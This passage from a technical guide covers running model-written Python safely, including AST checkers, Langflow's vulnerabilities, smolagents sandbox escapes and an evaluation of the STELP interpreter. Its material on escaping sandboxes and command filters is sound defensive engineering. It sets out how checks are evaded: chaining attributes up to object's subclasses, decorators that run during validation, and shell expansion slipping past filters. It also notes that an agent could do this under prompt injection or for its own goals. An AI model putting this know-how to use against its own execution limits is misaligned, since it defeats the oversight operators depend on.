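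Strict rules cause less trouble for models than for human programmers. The programmer Simon Willison made this point after trying Monty, a tool that runs a small subset of Python and at the time didn't support classes. Models are good at reading an error message and rewriting their code. Rejecting the travel program therefore probably adds one more pass through the model, and listing the permitted features in the prompt can avoid that extra pass.

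Specific error messages also help a model evade the checker, because each message shows which rule to work around. The host program should keep a record of rejected code, and it should stop and alert a person after a few rejections in the same task. Repeated attempts to reach special attributes deserve a closer look than repeated attempts to use a lambda, which suggest a bad prompt.

Some false alarms come from mistakes in the checker. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 tree checks for control programs written by models. Some of them look for hidden state, such as a value stored in a global variable or on a function object that a later call can reuse. A program with hidden state can behave differently when it gets the same input twice. The checks found real cases, but one security rule also produced false warnings because it didn't recognize names defined inside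 nested helper functions. Python's scoping rules are fairly complicated, and a checker that implements only some of them will misjudge valid programs.

### What a tree check can't determine

Much of what a Python program does depends on values that exist only while it runs. For example, code can compute the name of an attribute:

```python
value = getattr(flight, field)
```

The call `getattr(obj, field)` reads the attribute whose name is stored in the variable `field`. The syntax tree contains the word `field` but not the name the variable will hold, so checking the tree can't always determine which attribute the code will read. A host program can leave `getattr` out of the namespace or replace it with a version that checks the name when it is called. django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference*, the documentation for a game server whose users write code, describes a replacement that raises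 an error for any name beginning with an underscore.

Every Python value links to its class, classes link to related classes, and functions link to the namespace where they were defined. Code that can follow these links freely may reach functions that the host program never gave it, as happened in Semantic Kernel. DrugClaw's proxy blocks such links on the database object, but strings and lists also link to their classes, so a policy needs to cover attribute access on every value in the program.

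One solution is to change the code as well as check it. RestrictedPython rewrites each attribute access to go through a guard function, which receives the actual object and name when the program runs. The system in *STELP* (2026) also transforms programs before running them.

A permitted function can do harm with the wrong arguments, as when `book_flight` gets the wrong id. Even a pure calculation can be a problem. For example, DrugClaw permits `re`, Python's text-search module, and some search patterns take extremely long on certain texts. The checker could inspect a pattern written out in the program, but not one that it assembles from data as it runs.

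The checker also can't always tell whether a program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program. No procedure can always decide whether a program will reach a particular call either, such as the one to `book_flight`. To avoid missing any program that would reach the call, a checker can flag every program that contains it, including those where it would never run.

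It can also restrict the language until every program must finish, but this takes more than a ban on `while`. The following loop never ends by itself, because it adds an item to the list each time it reads one:

```python
for flight in flights:
    flights.append(flight)
```

A function that calls itself can also run for a very long time. Even a program that is certain to finish, such as a loop that counts to a trillion, may be too slow to be useful. Every design therefore needs a time limit. DrugClaw sets an alarm inside the process that runs the code, but Python normally responds to alarms only between its own instructions, so one long operation in a compiled library can delay the response. Stopping the code from a separate process is more reliable.

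Fixing a checker after each attack doesn't necessarily make it complete. n8n, a platform for automating workflows, lets users add Python code and restricts what the code can do. *CVE-2026-0863 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an escape from these restrictions through string formatting and exception handling. In June 2026 the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE published details of two more flaws. *CVE-2026-49444* describes another escape that let a user run arbitrary code, and *CVE-2026-56777* describes a way around the syntax tree check that could expose secrets stored in environment variables.

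All three flaws require a logged-in user, but a model manipulated by prompt injection could write the same kind of code. The harm depended on where n8n ran the code. In one configuration, the first flaw could give an attacker control of the whole n8n installation, while in the other, the attacker's code ran in a container separate from the main program. RestrictedPython's developers write in its documentation that the library "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment", and that compiling restricted code isn't enough because calls to libraries remain available.

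### Matching the checker to the executor

A checker has to interpret code the same way as the program that will execute it. For Python, the host program can largely ensure this by compiling the syntax tree it has checked. Shell commands are harder to check because the shell, the program that interprets text typed into a terminal, rewrites them before running them. For instance, it replaces variables with their values and wildcards with lists of matching files. When a checker can't determine what the code means, it should reject the code or ask a person.

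OpenAI's coding agent Codex limits the kinds of script it tries to interpret. According to *Rules*, OpenAI's documentation for the agent's command policy, users can allow commands, forbid them or require approval for them, based on their first words. These rules decide which commands can run outside the agent's sandbox. If a script is a simple chain of commands made of plain words, Codex splits it and checks each command separately. The strictest result applies to the whole script, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't approve a script that adds files to a project and then deletes the disk's contents. If the script contains variables, wildcards, redirected output or loops, Codex treats it as one call to the shell, which the rule for `git add` doesn't cover.

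Anthropic describes similar behavior in its coding agent, Claude Code. Every part of a compound command needs permission, and the agent asks the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. It normally treats file searches with `find` as harmless, but asks first if the command contains an unquoted wildcard, because the shell could expand it into an option that deletes files.

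Many other agents have weaker filters. According to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*, the security company Adversa AI tested eleven popular open-source agents in 2026 and found that ten had inadequate command filters, because the filters checked text that the shell would later change.

Even a careful filter covers only the forms of a command that its author expected. Anthropic calls rules about a command's arguments fragile. For example, a rule meant to limit downloads to GitHub addresses beginning with `http` won't match the same address with `https`. The agent then asks for permission unnecessarily, but the same kind of gap in a rule that forbids a command can let the command through. Anthropic therefore warns in its documentation that such a rule isn't a security boundary around a program, and recommends a sandbox for limits on files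 and network access that must hold however the model writes the command.

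## Turning a code string into a callable function

The host program can discard the travel program after running it, but some systems keep model-written code as a function so that they can call it again with different arguments. For example, an agent that has worked out how to find cheap flights can save the steps as a new tool. Platforms for building agents do something similar for human users. In Langflow, an open-source platform that IBM now maintains, users connect components in a visual editor, and each component is a piece of Python that they can rewrite. Langflow 1.9 also added a component that turns business rules written in plain language into code that checks tool calls, and the host program has to load that generated code too.

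Suppose the travel agent writes this tool for itself:

```python
def cheapest_flight(origin, destination, date, limit=500):
    cheapest = None
    for flight in search_flights(origin, destination, date):
        if flight["price"] < limit:
            cheapest = flight
            limit = flight["price"]
    return cheapest
```

The limit drops each time the loop finds a cheaper flight, so the function returns the cheapest flight under 500, or `None` if there isn't one. To get from this text to a callable, an object that the program can invoke, the host program compiles the text, executes it in a namespace, and takes the function out by name:

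```python
code = compile(source, "cheapest_flight", "exec")
namespace = {"search_flights": search_flights}
exec(code, namespace)
cheapest_flight = namespace["cheapest_flight"]
```

`compile` produces bytecode in two layers. The outer layer has a few instructions that create a function and store it under the name `cheapest_flight`. It also holds the bytecode for the function's body as a constant. `exec` runs only the outer layer, so no search takes place yet. The last line then reads the function from the namespace dictionary.

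The function stays linked to this namespace and looks up `search_flights` there on every call. If the host program later stores a test version under that name, the saved tool will use the test version. If several generated tools share a namespace, each can also overwrite helper functions that the others use. Giving each tool a fresh namespace prevents this.

`exec` also accepts two separate tables, one for global names and one for local names. Python then stores new functions in the local table but looks up the names they use in the global one. A function that relies on a helper defined beside it will load without an error but fail when the host program calls it. With a single table, Python can find the helper.

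### What runs when Python creates a function

Definition time is when Python creates the function, and call time is when its body runs. Parts of a definition outside the body can contain code too, and Python runs most of it at definition time. This harmless example prints a message whenever one of its parts runs:

```python
def note(label, value=None):
    print(label)
    return value

@note("decorator", lambda function: function)   # definition time
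def fare(price,
         seats=note("default value", 1),        # definition time
         tax: note("annotation", float) = 0):   # depends on version
    note("body")                                # call time
    return price * seats + tax

class Ticket:
    note("class body")                          # definition time
    def __init__(self):
        note("constructor")                     # on calling Ticket()
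```

Executing this text prints "decorator", "default value" and "class body", although nothing has called `fare` or created a `Ticket`. In Python 3.13 and earlier it also prints "annotation", after "default value".

A decorator is an expression after an `@` sign. When Python defines the decorated function, it evaluates this expression and passes the new function to the result, which can return a replacement. Python also calculates each default value once, at definition time, and stores it for later calls. A class body is ordinary code that Python runs from top to bottom to build the class. Methods follow the same rules as other functions, so their decorators and defaults run at definition time but their bodies don't.

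Annotations are notes about types, such as `float` for the tax. Up to version 3.13, Python evaluates the annotations on parameters and return values when it creates the function, unless the source was compiled with `from __future__ import annotations`, which keeps them as text. From version 3.14, Python evaluates annotations only when code accesses them.

The change in 3.14 only delays the problem. `inspect.signature`, the standard function for reading another function's parameters, evaluates the annotations by default. A host program could therefore create a function without running the code in its annotations, then run that code when it checks the signature. Software that generates a tool's schema from its type hints can do the same. Reading the parameters from the syntax tree avoids this because it doesn't evaluate anything.

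By default, `compile` applies the `__future__` settings of the file that calls it to the code it compiles. The same generated function could therefore evaluate its annotations at definition time in one host program and keep them as text in another.

### How Langflow's validator ran the code it was checking

Langflow's editor can check a component's code for mistakes before the user saves it. It sends the code to `/api/v1/validate/code` on the server, which returns a list of errors. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) explains how this check let anyone on the network take over the server (CVE-2025-3248).

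The server parsed the code into a syntax tree and selected the import statements and function definitions. It tested each import by importing the module. In simplified form, it tested the functions like this:

```python
for node in ast.parse(source).body:
    if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef):
        module = ast.Module(body=[node], type_ignores=[])
        code = compile(module, "<string>", "exec")
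        exec(code, globals().copy())
```

The code never calls the functions, so it appears only to register them. Sunkavally found the `exec` within minutes but couldn't exploit it at first. Attempts to overwrite functions the server was already using failed. Sunkavally then noticed that a `FunctionDef` node includes the function's decorators, so an attacker could put code in a decorator and the server would run it while "validating" the function. After the vulnerability became public, another researcher showed that default argument values worked too.

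Three other decisions made the error worse. The endpoint required no login. The server returned error messages to the sender, so an attacker could raise an error containing stolen data and read it in the reply. The submitted code ran in a copy of the validator's namespace. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* notes that this copy included Python's built-in functions and the modules already loaded there. Copying the namespace keeps new names out of the original, but both namespaces still refer to the same objects.

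The `exec` also added little to the check, because parsing and compiling had already caught the syntax errors. Executing a function definition can reveal some errors, such as an unknown name in a default value, but it can't detect mistakes in the body if the body never runs.

Horizon3, the security company that published Sunkavally's analysis, reported the vulnerability on 22 February 2025. Langflow's developers merged a fix on 5 March and released it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. By 9 April a working exploit was public, and more than 500 Langflow servers were visible on an internet scanning service.

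### A login in front of the same code

Langflow 1.3.0 required a login to use the validator, but the validator still executed function definitions. Sunkavally noted that this let an ordinary user gain a superuser's powers, but he also noted that Langflow already let every user run Python on the server by design. If everyone with an account is trusted to run code, requiring a login is a reasonable security boundary.

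That reasoning fails if anyone can get an account. Langflow's automatic login, meant for development on a single machine, was on by default. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), it gave anyone on the network a long-lived superuser token, and attackers could then run code through the validator. Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) covers the remaining `exec` in versions up to 1.10.0, and CVE-2026-9198 covers the combination of the two flaws.

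Accounts disagree about whether attackers had to log in to reach the `exec` call. Another CVE entry for the call, CVE-2026-0770, covers versions up to 1.7.3. Vaghela, in *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution*, says attackers needed no account, even with automatic login off, and Resecurity also calls the address unauthenticated. In its description of CVE-2026-8481, IBM says the attacker had to be logged in, which fits Sunkavally's account of the 2025 fix. Either way, nothing after the login limited what the code could do.

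Version 1.10.1 removed the `exec` from the validator, more than a year after 1.3.0. According to Vaghela, the validator now compiles each function without executing it and still reports syntax and import errors. The developers added a test that submits a function whose default value would write a file and checks that no file appears. Any project that validates generated code could use a similar test, with separate cases for decorators, annotations and class bodies.

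The import check is also risky because importing a module runs its top-level code. Sunkavally couldn't exploit this without first placing a file where Python looks for modules, but a separate flaw that lets attackers write files might make that possible. For a top-level module, `importlib.util.find_spec` can usually check whether the module is installed without running it.

### Other routes to the same error

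Langflow also executed submitted code outside its validator. Users can share a flow, a set of connected components, through a public link that requires no login. OSV's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) describes a flaw in this feature (CVE-2026-33017). A visitor could send a replacement for the stored flow, with new component code, and the server would build that version instead.

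Building a flow executed its components' function definitions, class definitions and top-level assignments. An assignment such as `x = f()` calls `f` immediately, so the visitor's code ran before the flow started. Requiring a login couldn't fix this, because the feature exists for people without accounts. The advisory recommended that the server accept only inputs from visitors and always load the flow's code from the database. Version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw, but according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519*, visitors could supply component code through the same address until version 1.9.2.

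Langflow also had settings that blocked custom code or restricted it to superusers. Several flaws let code reach the executor without passing the relevant check:

- In IBM's *Flow Validation Bypass via Empty Component Type Field*, the validator skipped any component whose type was missing, but the server still ran that component's code.
- Rapid7 describes a check on each component's main source field that ignored the fields holding generated policy code. The server ran that code later, when an agent used a tool the policy was meant to guard.
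- The component in IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* could run Python but lacked the check that other code-running components had.
- IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass* (2026) describes a superuser-only rule that worked at the address for creating components but not at the one for building flows.

In each case, a policy existed, but one path to `exec` didn't apply it. A more robust design runs all generated code through a single function that contains the policy check. Developers can then search the project for any other use of `exec` or `eval` and treat it as a bug.

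### The attacks of 2026

The security company VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) counts only one Langflow vulnerability with evidence of real attacks before 2026, and 11 more in 2026. In about half of the 12, the server runs code it was sent. The others include file paths that attackers could manipulate and missing permission checks.

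The decoys recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three of the vulnerabilities, including CVE-2025-3248, which shows that attackers look for these servers and know how to use the flaws. The count doesn't measure how many organizations lost data, because one attacker can make thousands of attempts.

One attacker entered a decoy server in April 2026 through CVE-2025-3248, a year after the fix. The attacker began mining cryptocurrency on the server in late May and turned off its audit log in June. The attacker then used another flaw, CVE-2026-0769, to plant another program and began scanning for new targets. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), that flaw was in a function that evaluates component code, and the organization had reported it in July 2025. A different attacker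 used a file-writing flaw to install a program that collects passwords and keys. Langflow servers often hold such credentials because their agents need them to reach models and databases.

VulnCheck's table ends on 11 August. Later that month, attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-0768, which SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* locates in the component editor's code validator. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* reports more than 360 attempts from about 20 addresses on VulnCheck's decoys by 1 September.

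On that day Langflow released versions 1.11.6 and 1.12.0, which according to Holm Security hardened the validation of custom components. Version 1.12.0 also added an optional sandbox for components that run code. Langflow hadn't confirmed that the hardening fixed CVE-2026-0768, so Holm Security recommended upgrading but treating the fix as unverified. The compile-only validator in 1.10.1 checks code without running it, so Holm Security's article is wrong to say that running code is the only way to check whether it is valid.

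In late October, after the September release, IBM disclosed four more flaws in every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that one of them let people without an account run code. Version 1.13.0 fixed the flaws and turned automatic login off by default. Since version 1.13.2, according to Langflow's *Block custom components*, only superusers can write component code unless an administrator changes the setting. The developers no longer trust everyone with an account on a multi-user server, only administrators.

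### When a model writes the component

The attackers in these cases sent code directly to a server over the network, so they didn't need to manipulate a model. But `exec` runs code the same way no matter who wrote it, so a validator that executes definitions would also run a harmful decorator written by a model, whether the model wrote it by mistake, because of a prompt injection, or in pursuit of its own goal.

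Langflow's Assistant, a feature that writes components on request, had this problem, which GitHub's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* (2026) describes. The server took a code block from the model's reply and looked for a class in it. To validate the class, the server executed its definition, retrieved it by name and created an instance. The developers wanted to catch errors that appear only when a component starts, such as an input and an output with the same name. Creating an instance also runs the constructor, so this validator ran more of the submitted code than the one for functions did.

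The extraction step was permissive too. The server accepted code blocks with no closing fence, so a truncated reply could reach the validator. If none of the blocks looked like a component, the server took the first one, so a block that the model had included only as an example could also reach the validator.

An attacker needed access to the Assistant and a way to influence the model's output, which a logged-in user could do by asking for harmful code. GitHub recommends removing all execution from validation and treating model output as untrusted text. If an application has to run generated code, it should require explicit approval and execute it in a sandbox outside the main server process. Langflow fixed this flaw in version 1.9.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33873*, but IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution* describes weaknesses in how later versions scanned and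 validated generated components. One of the October flaws let a user with few privileges get the Assistant to generate or submit a component that ran operating system commands.

If the component declares its inputs and outputs as data, the host program can check for duplicate names by comparing the names in the syntax tree, without running the code. Finding errors that appear only when code runs requires a test run with the same isolation and permissions as real use.

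### Calling existing functions from a string

Developers sometimes execute a model's output as code even when it is only a call to an existing function. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard does this in its multi-turn tests, running the model's calls on simulated services. G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's repository, dates these tests to September 2024.

In the 2025 version of the source code, each call reaches the executor as a string. The software adds the name of the right simulated object in front of the function name. It then refuses a few function names, such as `kill`, `exit` and `popen`, and passes the rest to `eval`. In simplified form, this is the difference between that approach and the dispatch table described earlier:

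```python
eval("travel.book_flight(flight_id='TP481', seats=2)")

dispatch("book_flight", {"flight_id": "TP481", "seats": 2})
```

Both lines make the same call. In the first, the arguments are code, and the list of refused names covers only the outermost function, so the evaluator relies on its earlier decoding step to reduce the arguments to plain values. In the second, the arguments are already values, and the table is an allowlist.

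The shortcut is defensible for a benchmark that runs on a disposable machine, uses test questions written by its own developers, and calls simulated services that can't buy real tickets. An agent that reads strangers' messages should use the dispatch table, which takes only a few more lines of code.

### A safer way to build the function

A dispatch table isn't enough for `cheapest_flight`, because the function doesn't exist until the model writes it. The host program can still reject everything that would run at definition time apart from the creation of the function itself:

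```python
def build_function(source, name, parameters, defaults):
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    if len(tree.body) != 1 or type(tree.body[0]) is not ast.FunctionDef:
        raise ValueError("write one ordinary function and nothing else")
    function = tree.body[0]
    args = function.args
    if function.decorator_list or getattr(function, "type_params", None):
        raise ValueError("decorators and type parameters not permitted")
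    if args.posonlyargs or args.vararg or args.kwonlyargs or args.kwarg:
        raise ValueError("use ordinary parameters only")
    if function.returns or any(a.annotation for a in args.args):
        raise ValueError("leave out the annotations")
    if not all(isinstance(d, ast.Constant) for d in args.defaults):
        raise ValueError("default values must be constants")

    found = (function.name,
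             [a.arg for a in args.args],
             [d.value for d in args.defaults])
    if found != (name, parameters, defaults):
        raise ValueError("the signature does not match the schema")
    for statement in function.body:
        check(statement)

    code = compile(tree, name, "exec", dont_inherit=True)
    namespace = {"__builtins__": {}, "search_flights": search_flights}
    exec(code, namespace)
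    return namespace[name]
```

For the travel tool, the host program passes the name `cheapest_flight`, the four parameter names and the single default, 500. `check` is the checker from the previous section, with `Return` added to its permitted node types, `search_flights` as the only permitted function, and no permitted modules. The permitted node types still exclude `FunctionDef`, so the body can't define further functions, which could have decorators. The namespace is new, and it has no built-in functions because this tool doesn't use any.

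These rules reject some harmless code. For example, Python parses `-1` as an operation on the number 1, so a default of `-1` isn't a constant in the tree. A model can easily work around this by setting the value in the function body. Annotations are useful to human readers, but here the schema already records the types.

Comparing the signature with the schema catches ordinary mistakes, such as swapping the origin and destination. It also catches unexpected parameter names, which the checker misses because it examines `Name` nodes and the tree stores parameter names as plain strings. Without the comparison, a function could have a parameter called `search_flights`, and the permitted call to `search_flights` in its body would invoke whatever the caller passed in.

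The host program shouldn't give the agent the bare function. It can wrap the function in another one that checks the arguments and sets a time limit:

```python
def make_tool(source, spec, approved):
    digest = hashlib.sha256(source.encode()).hexdigest()
    if digest not in approved:
        raise ValueError("nobody has approved this source")

    def tool(**arguments):
        check_arguments(spec, arguments)
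        return run_in_worker(source, spec, arguments, seconds=5)
    return tool
```

`check_arguments` applies the same tests as the dispatch table. `run_in_worker` is a placeholder for code that sends the source to a separate process, which calls `build_function` and then calls the function it returns. The host program kills the process if it takes more than five seconds. `run_in_worker` sends the source instead of the function because Python normally passes a function between processes by transmitting only its module and name, and a generated function has no module that the new process could import.

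Creating the function in the separate process isolates the code that runs while the function is being defined. Langflow's documentation warns that its sandbox doesn't isolate custom components, because the server compiles and executes them in its own process before involving the sandbox. An application that creates the function in its main process and isolates only the call has the same gap.

The hash is a short fingerprint of the source that changes if anyone edits a single character. It ties an approval to a particular text, so a model can't get one version approved and then substitute another. This matters more for saved tools than for programs that run once. If a malicious web page leads the model to write a bad tool, the tool could still be in use weeks later, long after the page has left the model's input.

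Langflow uses a related method when a server blocks custom code. It identifies each component in a saved flow and runs the server's own copy instead of the saved code. Old flows therefore keep working after updates to built-in components, though administrators can require an exact match instead. For model-written tools, the exact match is the safer default, because nobody has reviewed a replacement.

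A matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since someone approved it. The reviewer may have missed a mistake, and the same text can behave differently if `search_flights` changes. The host program should therefore store the schema, the Python version and the versions of the permitted functions with the hash, and request a new review when any of them changes.

Several dangers remain after these steps. The function can use a lot of memory before the five seconds are up, so the process also needs a memory limit. Killing the process doesn't undo requests it has already sent. A tool with access to `book_flight` could buy the wrong ticket even if its signature is valid. The ordinary Python interpreter still executes the body with all of the language's features available, so an attacker could escape the function's restrictions through a single construct that the checker wrongly permits.

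## Executing the tree in a restricted interpreter

The simplest way to run checked code with fewer powers is to give `exec` a short table of built-in functions in place of the full one:

```python
namespace = {
    "__builtins__": {"min": min, "len": len, "print": print},
    "search_flights": search_flights,
    "book_flight": book_flight,
}
exec(code, namespace)
```

The travel program runs as before, because it needs only `min` and the two tools. A program that calls `open` to read a file or tries to import a module stops with an error. The shorter table takes one line to write, and it stops careless model-generated code from saving its results to disk.

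Leaving powerful functions out of the table does little against an attacker, who can still reach them through ordinary objects, as in the attack on Semantic Kernel. For example, `search_flights` links to the global names of its module, which belongs to the host program. Those names may include the airline's client software and a password, as well as Python's full set of built-in functions. Passing in this one tool therefore exposes everything the host program left out of the table.

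Code given no tools can start from a number or a string and follow its attributes up to `object`, the class from which all others descend. From there, the code can list the direct subclasses of `object`, and in many applications one of those can launch other programs.

Python's developers tried and failed to solve this problem. The standard library once included `rexec`, a module for running code with restricted privileges, but they disabled it in Python 2.3, released in 2003, because it had security holes they saw no easy way to fix. In 2013 Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, abandoned a later attempt called pysandbox and concluded that Python should run inside a sandbox rather than contain one. Some tools still restrict a Python process from within, but their aims are more modest. Hermetic's *Threat Model* recommends one of them for plugins and models that behave badly without being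 malicious, and states that it isn't a security boundary.

### Walking the tree

A restricted interpreter doesn't pass the code to `exec`. It goes through the syntax tree and carries out each node itself, using a separate piece of its own code for every node type it supports. Here is a very small one:

```python
class Interpreter:
    def __init__(self, tools, max_steps=10_000):
        self.tools = tools
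        self.variables = {}
        self.steps_left = max_steps

    def run(self, node):
        self.steps_left -= 1
        if self.steps_left < 0:
            raise RuntimeError("too many operations")
        kind = type(node).__name__
        method = getattr(self, "run_" + kind, None)
        if method is None:
            raise ValueError(f"{kind} is not supported")
        return method(node)

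    def run_Module(self, node):
        for statement in node.body:
            self.run(statement)

    def run_Expr(self, node):
        self.run(node.value)

    def run_Assign(self, node):
        target = node.targets[0]
        if len(node.targets) > 1 or type(target) is not ast.Name:
            raise ValueError("assign to a single name")
        self.variables[target.id] = self.run(node.value)

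    def run_Constant(self, node):
        return node.value

    def run_Name(self, node):
        if node.id not in self.variables:
            raise ValueError(f"{node.id} has no value")
        return self.variables[node.id]

    def run_Subscript(self, node):
        return self.run(node.value)[self.run(node.slice)]

    def run_Call(self, node):
        name = getattr(node.func, "id", None)
        if name not in self.tools or node.keywords:
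            raise ValueError("call a tool, with unnamed arguments only")
        arguments = [self.run(argument) for argument in node.args]
        return self.tools[name](*arguments)
```

It supports just enough of Python for a program that books the first flight in the search results:

```python
flights = search_flights("OSL", "LIS", "2027-03-14")
book_flight(flights[0]["id"])
```

The first statement is an `Assign` node. `run_Assign` checks that the left side is a plain name and passes the right side, a `Call` node, back to `run`. `run_Call` finds `search_flights` in the table of tools, turns the three constants into strings, and calls the real function. `run_Assign` then stores the returned list of flights in the dictionary `variables` under the name `flights`. This dictionary is separate from the host program's variables, and the model's code can't assign a name anywhere else.

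For the second statement, `run_Call` finds `book_flight` in the table but must evaluate the argument before calling the tool. It looks up `flights`, takes the first item, and reads the value stored under "id", which might be "TP481". Before the call, the host program can check the actual argument or ask a person for approval, as in Cloudflare's design. The interpreter can also record which earlier result the argument came from, as the CaMeL system does. The whole program takes 13 operations.

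The interpreter rejects a `while` loop because it has no method called `run_While`, and it will reject syntax added in future versions of Python for the same reason. It also rejects import statements. A developer who wants to permit `math` can add a `run_Import` method that checks each requested module against a list of allowed ones.

If the developer adds loops, each pass uses up operations, so an endless loop stops when the 10,000 run out. But the limit doesn't measure how much work each operation does. Raising a number to an enormous power takes only a few operations but can keep the processor busy for hours, so the host program still needs limits on time and memory.

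This interpreter raises an error for an unsupported node only when it reaches that node. If the program had a `while` loop on line three, the error would come after the purchase. Curiosity's *The language subset*, the documentation for another restricted interpreter, gives this as the reason to refuse unsupported code before running any of it. The host program can do the same here by checking the type of every node before execution starts.

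The original travel program needs `min` and a `lambda`, and each addition to the interpreter is another place to make a mistake. Attribute access is the most dangerous addition because the interpreter works with ordinary Python objects. A `run_Attribute` method that read any attribute the code named would again let the code get from values to their classes and from functions to their modules.

### The escapes from smolagents

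Smolagents is a library from the AI company Hugging Face for agents that write their actions in Python. Its `LocalPythonExecutor` is a much larger interpreter of the same kind. According to the *smolagents documentation*, it loads the syntax tree and executes it operation by operation. Hugging Face's early tutorial *Secure code execution* lists the interpreter's restrictions: code can import only modules on a list the developer supplies, a cap on the number of operations stops endless loops, and the interpreter won't run any operation it doesn't define.

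Hugging Face reported in the tutorial that it had used the interpreter for many purposes without any damage, but warned that it wasn't completely secure. If a developer permits Pillow, an image-editing library, a model could fill the disk by saving thousands of pictures. Permitting a module permits all of its functions. *Autonomous AI Agents*, an analysis by the security consultancy NCC Group, advises against adding any modules to the permitted list. If an agent needs a database or the internet, the developer should write a specific tool with its own constraints and leave the generated code to do logic, arithmetic and tool calls.

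Even a short list proved unsafe. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120* describes an escape from version 1.14.0, in which code could use permitted modules and functions to run anything on the host machine. Python modules keep the modules they import as attributes, so a harmless module can give code access to a dangerous one unless the interpreter checks what code reads from a module as well as what it imports. Version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw.

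OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.6 out of 10, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), an entry for the same flaw from Python's advisory database, rates it at 9.9. The higher score is based on the assumptions that the attack needs no user action and that the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the agent. The higher score fits better if the agent reads incoming email unattended in a process that holds cloud credentials.

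The security company JFrog found another escape (CVE-2025-9959), described in its *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025). The interpreter checked access to special attributes such as `__class__`, but code could bypass the check by supplying the attribute's name as a string. Code could start from a function that did nothing and reach the function's class, then `object`, then the list of loaded classes, and finally a class that starts other programs. An attacker would need a prompt injection to make the agent write such code. The flaw affected all versions before 1.21.0, including the one that fixed the first escape.

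Both escapes were possible because the interpreter controls which operations the code can perform but applies them to the host process's real Python objects. It would be safe only if its checks covered every operation on every object the code can reach, including objects from libraries the interpreter's developers have never seen.

Hugging Face now promises less security from its local executor. Its *Python code executors* reference for version 1.26.0 lists limits on imports, built-in functions and running time, but states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs developers to a remote executor for untrusted code. The local executor is still useful against mistakes, because a model that misremembers a function name won't accidentally follow a chain of four objects to a class that starts programs.

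### STELP's controls

*STELP* presents a restricted interpreter from the bank Capital One. A developer first chooses a "safe grammar", a list of permitted node types, along with lists of permitted modules, built-in functions and tools. STELP compares the syntax tree with the grammar, then executes the tree node by node and tracks the variables. As in the small interpreter above, each node type has its own function.

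In one of the paper's examples, a program searches Wikipedia, adds the result to a database, and then tries to open a network connection through `__import__`. STELP stops the program at this forbidden call, but that doesn't undo the change already made to the database.

STELP also controls how tools run. It sends tool calls through a separate proxy service to reduce the risk of leaking sensitive data. It can reject invalid arguments, limit how long each tool takes, and retry a failed tool after increasingly long waits. Developers can set the number of retries for each tool. That number should normally be zero for purchases, because a purchase that timed out may still have gone through, and a retry could repeat it.

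When STELP stops a program, it sends the error and the logs to another language model, Llama 3 70B, which writes a short explanation for the model that wrote the code. In a test where Llama 3.3 70B wrote the code, STELP accepted 90.2% of the programs after fewer than two retries, while 8% needed more than ten. The paper doesn't report how many of the repaired programs still solved their original tasks. A model can always get its program accepted by deleting the rejected code, which is fine if that code came from an injected attack but not if the task requires it. The feedback model also reads everything the program printed, so that output is another route for prompt injection.

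### How much STELP's results show

The main test used InjectedHumanEval, a dataset that Capital One's researchers built from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The original solutions were the safe samples. To create the unsafe ones, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to insert one of 12 kinds of flaw into a solution, such as an endless loop, a call to `eval` or an attempt to read a password file. People then reviewed the results and kept 470.

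STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for insecure patterns in generated code without running it, blocked 68% and allowed 93%.

The 98.1% figure overstates how much safe code STELP would accept elsewhere. The researchers wrote the configuration by hand to grant only the permissions that the safe samples needed, then tested it on those same samples. It permits eight standard modules, including `math` and `re`, but not `json` or `datetime`, so it would reject much of the harmless code that agents write. A better test would build the configuration from half of the safe samples and evaluate it on the other half.

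The unsafe samples were also fairly easy to catch. The reasons why STELP stopped them were:

| Reason | Programs |
|---|---|
| Called a function not on the list | 311 |
| Contained a `while True` loop | 70 |
| Raised an error such as a missing key or wrong type | 30 |
| Imported a module not on the list | 22 |
| Ran out of time | 19 |
| Nested loops or function calls too deeply | 13 |
| Used a forbidden node type | 5 |

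The first two rows account for 81% of the programs. Most of those calls and loops are visible in the syntax tree, so a static check would probably have caught them without a special interpreter. The 30 programs in the third row look like ordinary crashes that would also have happened in plain Python. Without them, the block rate would be about 94%. The paper would be more informative with results from plain `exec` on the same programs.

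None of the samples were adapted to the defense. The prompt told Llama that it was testing an interpreter that runs syntax trees, but didn't list the permitted functions or modules, and Llama couldn't try again after a failure. The researchers, however, made small adjustments to the configuration before reporting the perfect score. The people who broke smolagents studied its interpreter until they found an operation it failed to check. A test of 470 programs written without that kind of knowledge can't show how well STELP would withstand attackers who had studied it.

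Even for new programs of the same kind, STELP's zero misses in 470 are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who could submit 100 different programs would have a nearly even chance of getting one through.

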